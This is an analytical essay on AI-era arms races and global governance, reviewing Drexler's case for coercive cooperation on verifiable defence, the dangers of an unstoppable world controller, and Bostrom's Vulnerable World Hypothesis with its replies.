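*Coercive Cooperation*, an essay from Drexler's newsletter AI Prospects, argues that countries should press their rivals into arrangements that benefit both. He thinks advanced AI could make strong defences cheap and let countries verify that each other's weapons are defensive. If two rivals both choose verifiable defence, he gives each a payoff of 95. If only one tries to dominate, it gets 100 and the other gets −100. If both try, either might win or lose.

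On these figures, a country that chooses to race gets 200p − 100 on average, where p is its chance of winning. That is more than 95 only if p is above 97.5 percent. Drexler thinks governments race anyway because they do not believe mutual defence is possible, because their armed forces plan for victory, and because they expect the other side to cheat.

He would therefore use pressure, preferably through warnings rather than threats, a distinction he takes from the economist Thomas Schelling. A threat is a promise to punish, which the other side may not believe. A warning describes what would happen anyway, such as both countries building weapons that neither understands. He also wants arms makers and intelligence agencies to move into defence and verification, so that they have something to gain from the change.

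His figures still leave a reason to cheat, since a country that expects its rival to cooperate gets 100 by secretly trying to dominate and only 95 by cooperating. Suppose the rival discovers the cheating in time with probability q, and the result is then an even race worth 0 on average. Cheating is worth 100 × (1 − q), so a 5 percent chance of discovery removes the incentive to cheat. The honest country needs a much higher chance of discovery, because it loses 100 whenever it discovers the cheating too late. In a fast transition, it might have only days to discover it.

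The essay is more convincing about why cooperation would be worthwhile than about whether the defences would work. Drexler writes that advanced AI, "properly positioned, can thwart anything", but this depends on somebody positioning it properly. He mentions monitoring gene synthesis everywhere to prevent engineered pandemics, and concedes that intervention on this scale immediately suggests a dystopia.

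### A controller that nobody can stop

If the world created a body able to stop every first mover, that body would itself have the decisive strategic advantage it was meant to prevent. It would have to watch nearly everyone to find secret projects inside the most powerful countries. It would also need better technology than anyone else, and permission to use it, to defeat a project that had already been growing for weeks.

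Even if its first leaders were admirable, so much power would attract people who wanted it for themselves, and would give outsiders a strong reason to bribe or blackmail the staff. Like any singleton, it would have no rival to step in if it went wrong. Robin Hanson warns, in a point the Foresight Institute chapter repeats, that a world government is a single point of failure, so if it destroyed itself, it could destroy civilisation too. Even planning such a body might provoke a preventive attack by a country that expected to lose its independence.

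A faster transition makes the objection stronger. Courts and committees need time to review a decision. A body that had to stop a dangerous project within hours would act before anyone had reviewed its decision, so others would have less chance to stop it from making a mistake.

One option is to separate detecting violations from punishing them. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear plants but has no army, so it could never take over the world. But it also could not prevent North Korea from leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and testing a bomb in 2006. Other countries had more than three years to respond and failed to agree on anything that worked. They would have had even less chance of agreeing on an effective response if the technology had developed faster.

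Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives the main argument for accepting a much stronger controller. He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (useful) or grey (mixed), but there may be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, he imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If a billion people could do it and only one in ten million wanted to, there would be a hundred attempts.

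No law passed afterwards would help. Bostrom concludes that a world with such a technology would need police who can prevent nearly every attempt to misuse it and a way to make all states cooperate, and that it has neither today. As an example of what the policing might involve, he imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, while computers and officials look for signs of danger. He estimates that this would cost less than 1 percent of world output. Making states cooperate would also matter if a new weapon made it safe to strike first, as Gubrud feared fleets built by assemblers would.

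He does not recommend building this system now, and he recognises that it could help a tyrant. He claims only that if there is a black ball in the urn and people keep drawing, they will need something like this system. That is hard to dispute for a weapon anyone can make at home, but less clear for technologies that need chip factories or enormous data centres, because governments can watch those facilities without watching everyone.

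Miller, Peterson and Duettmann reply that people often can't tell how dangerous a technology is when they invent it. People may disagree about the danger, and it may grow as more of them use the technology. The three think many independent groups would notice this sooner and find more remedies than one central office. For biology, they favour a public "weather map" of dangerous germs, with contributions from scientists everywhere. This is a good reply where the harm develops slowly enough for people to learn from it. It does not address the home-made nuclear bomb, for which they rely instead on defensive systems that monitor one another.

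The two risks also add up differently over time. If a world authority had a 0.2 percent chance each year of becoming a permanent tyranny, the chance over a century would be about 18 percent. Accepting that risk would make sense only if the authority prevented a greater one, and nobody can measure either. Limiting the authority to ten years would cut the risk to about 2 percent, but only if its leaders gave up power at the end.

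Bostrom also considers preparing strong surveillance without switching it on. If somebody discovered a black ball, this could save years that governments wouldn't have in a fast transition. But the same preparation would also let any president switch the surveillance on for another reason.
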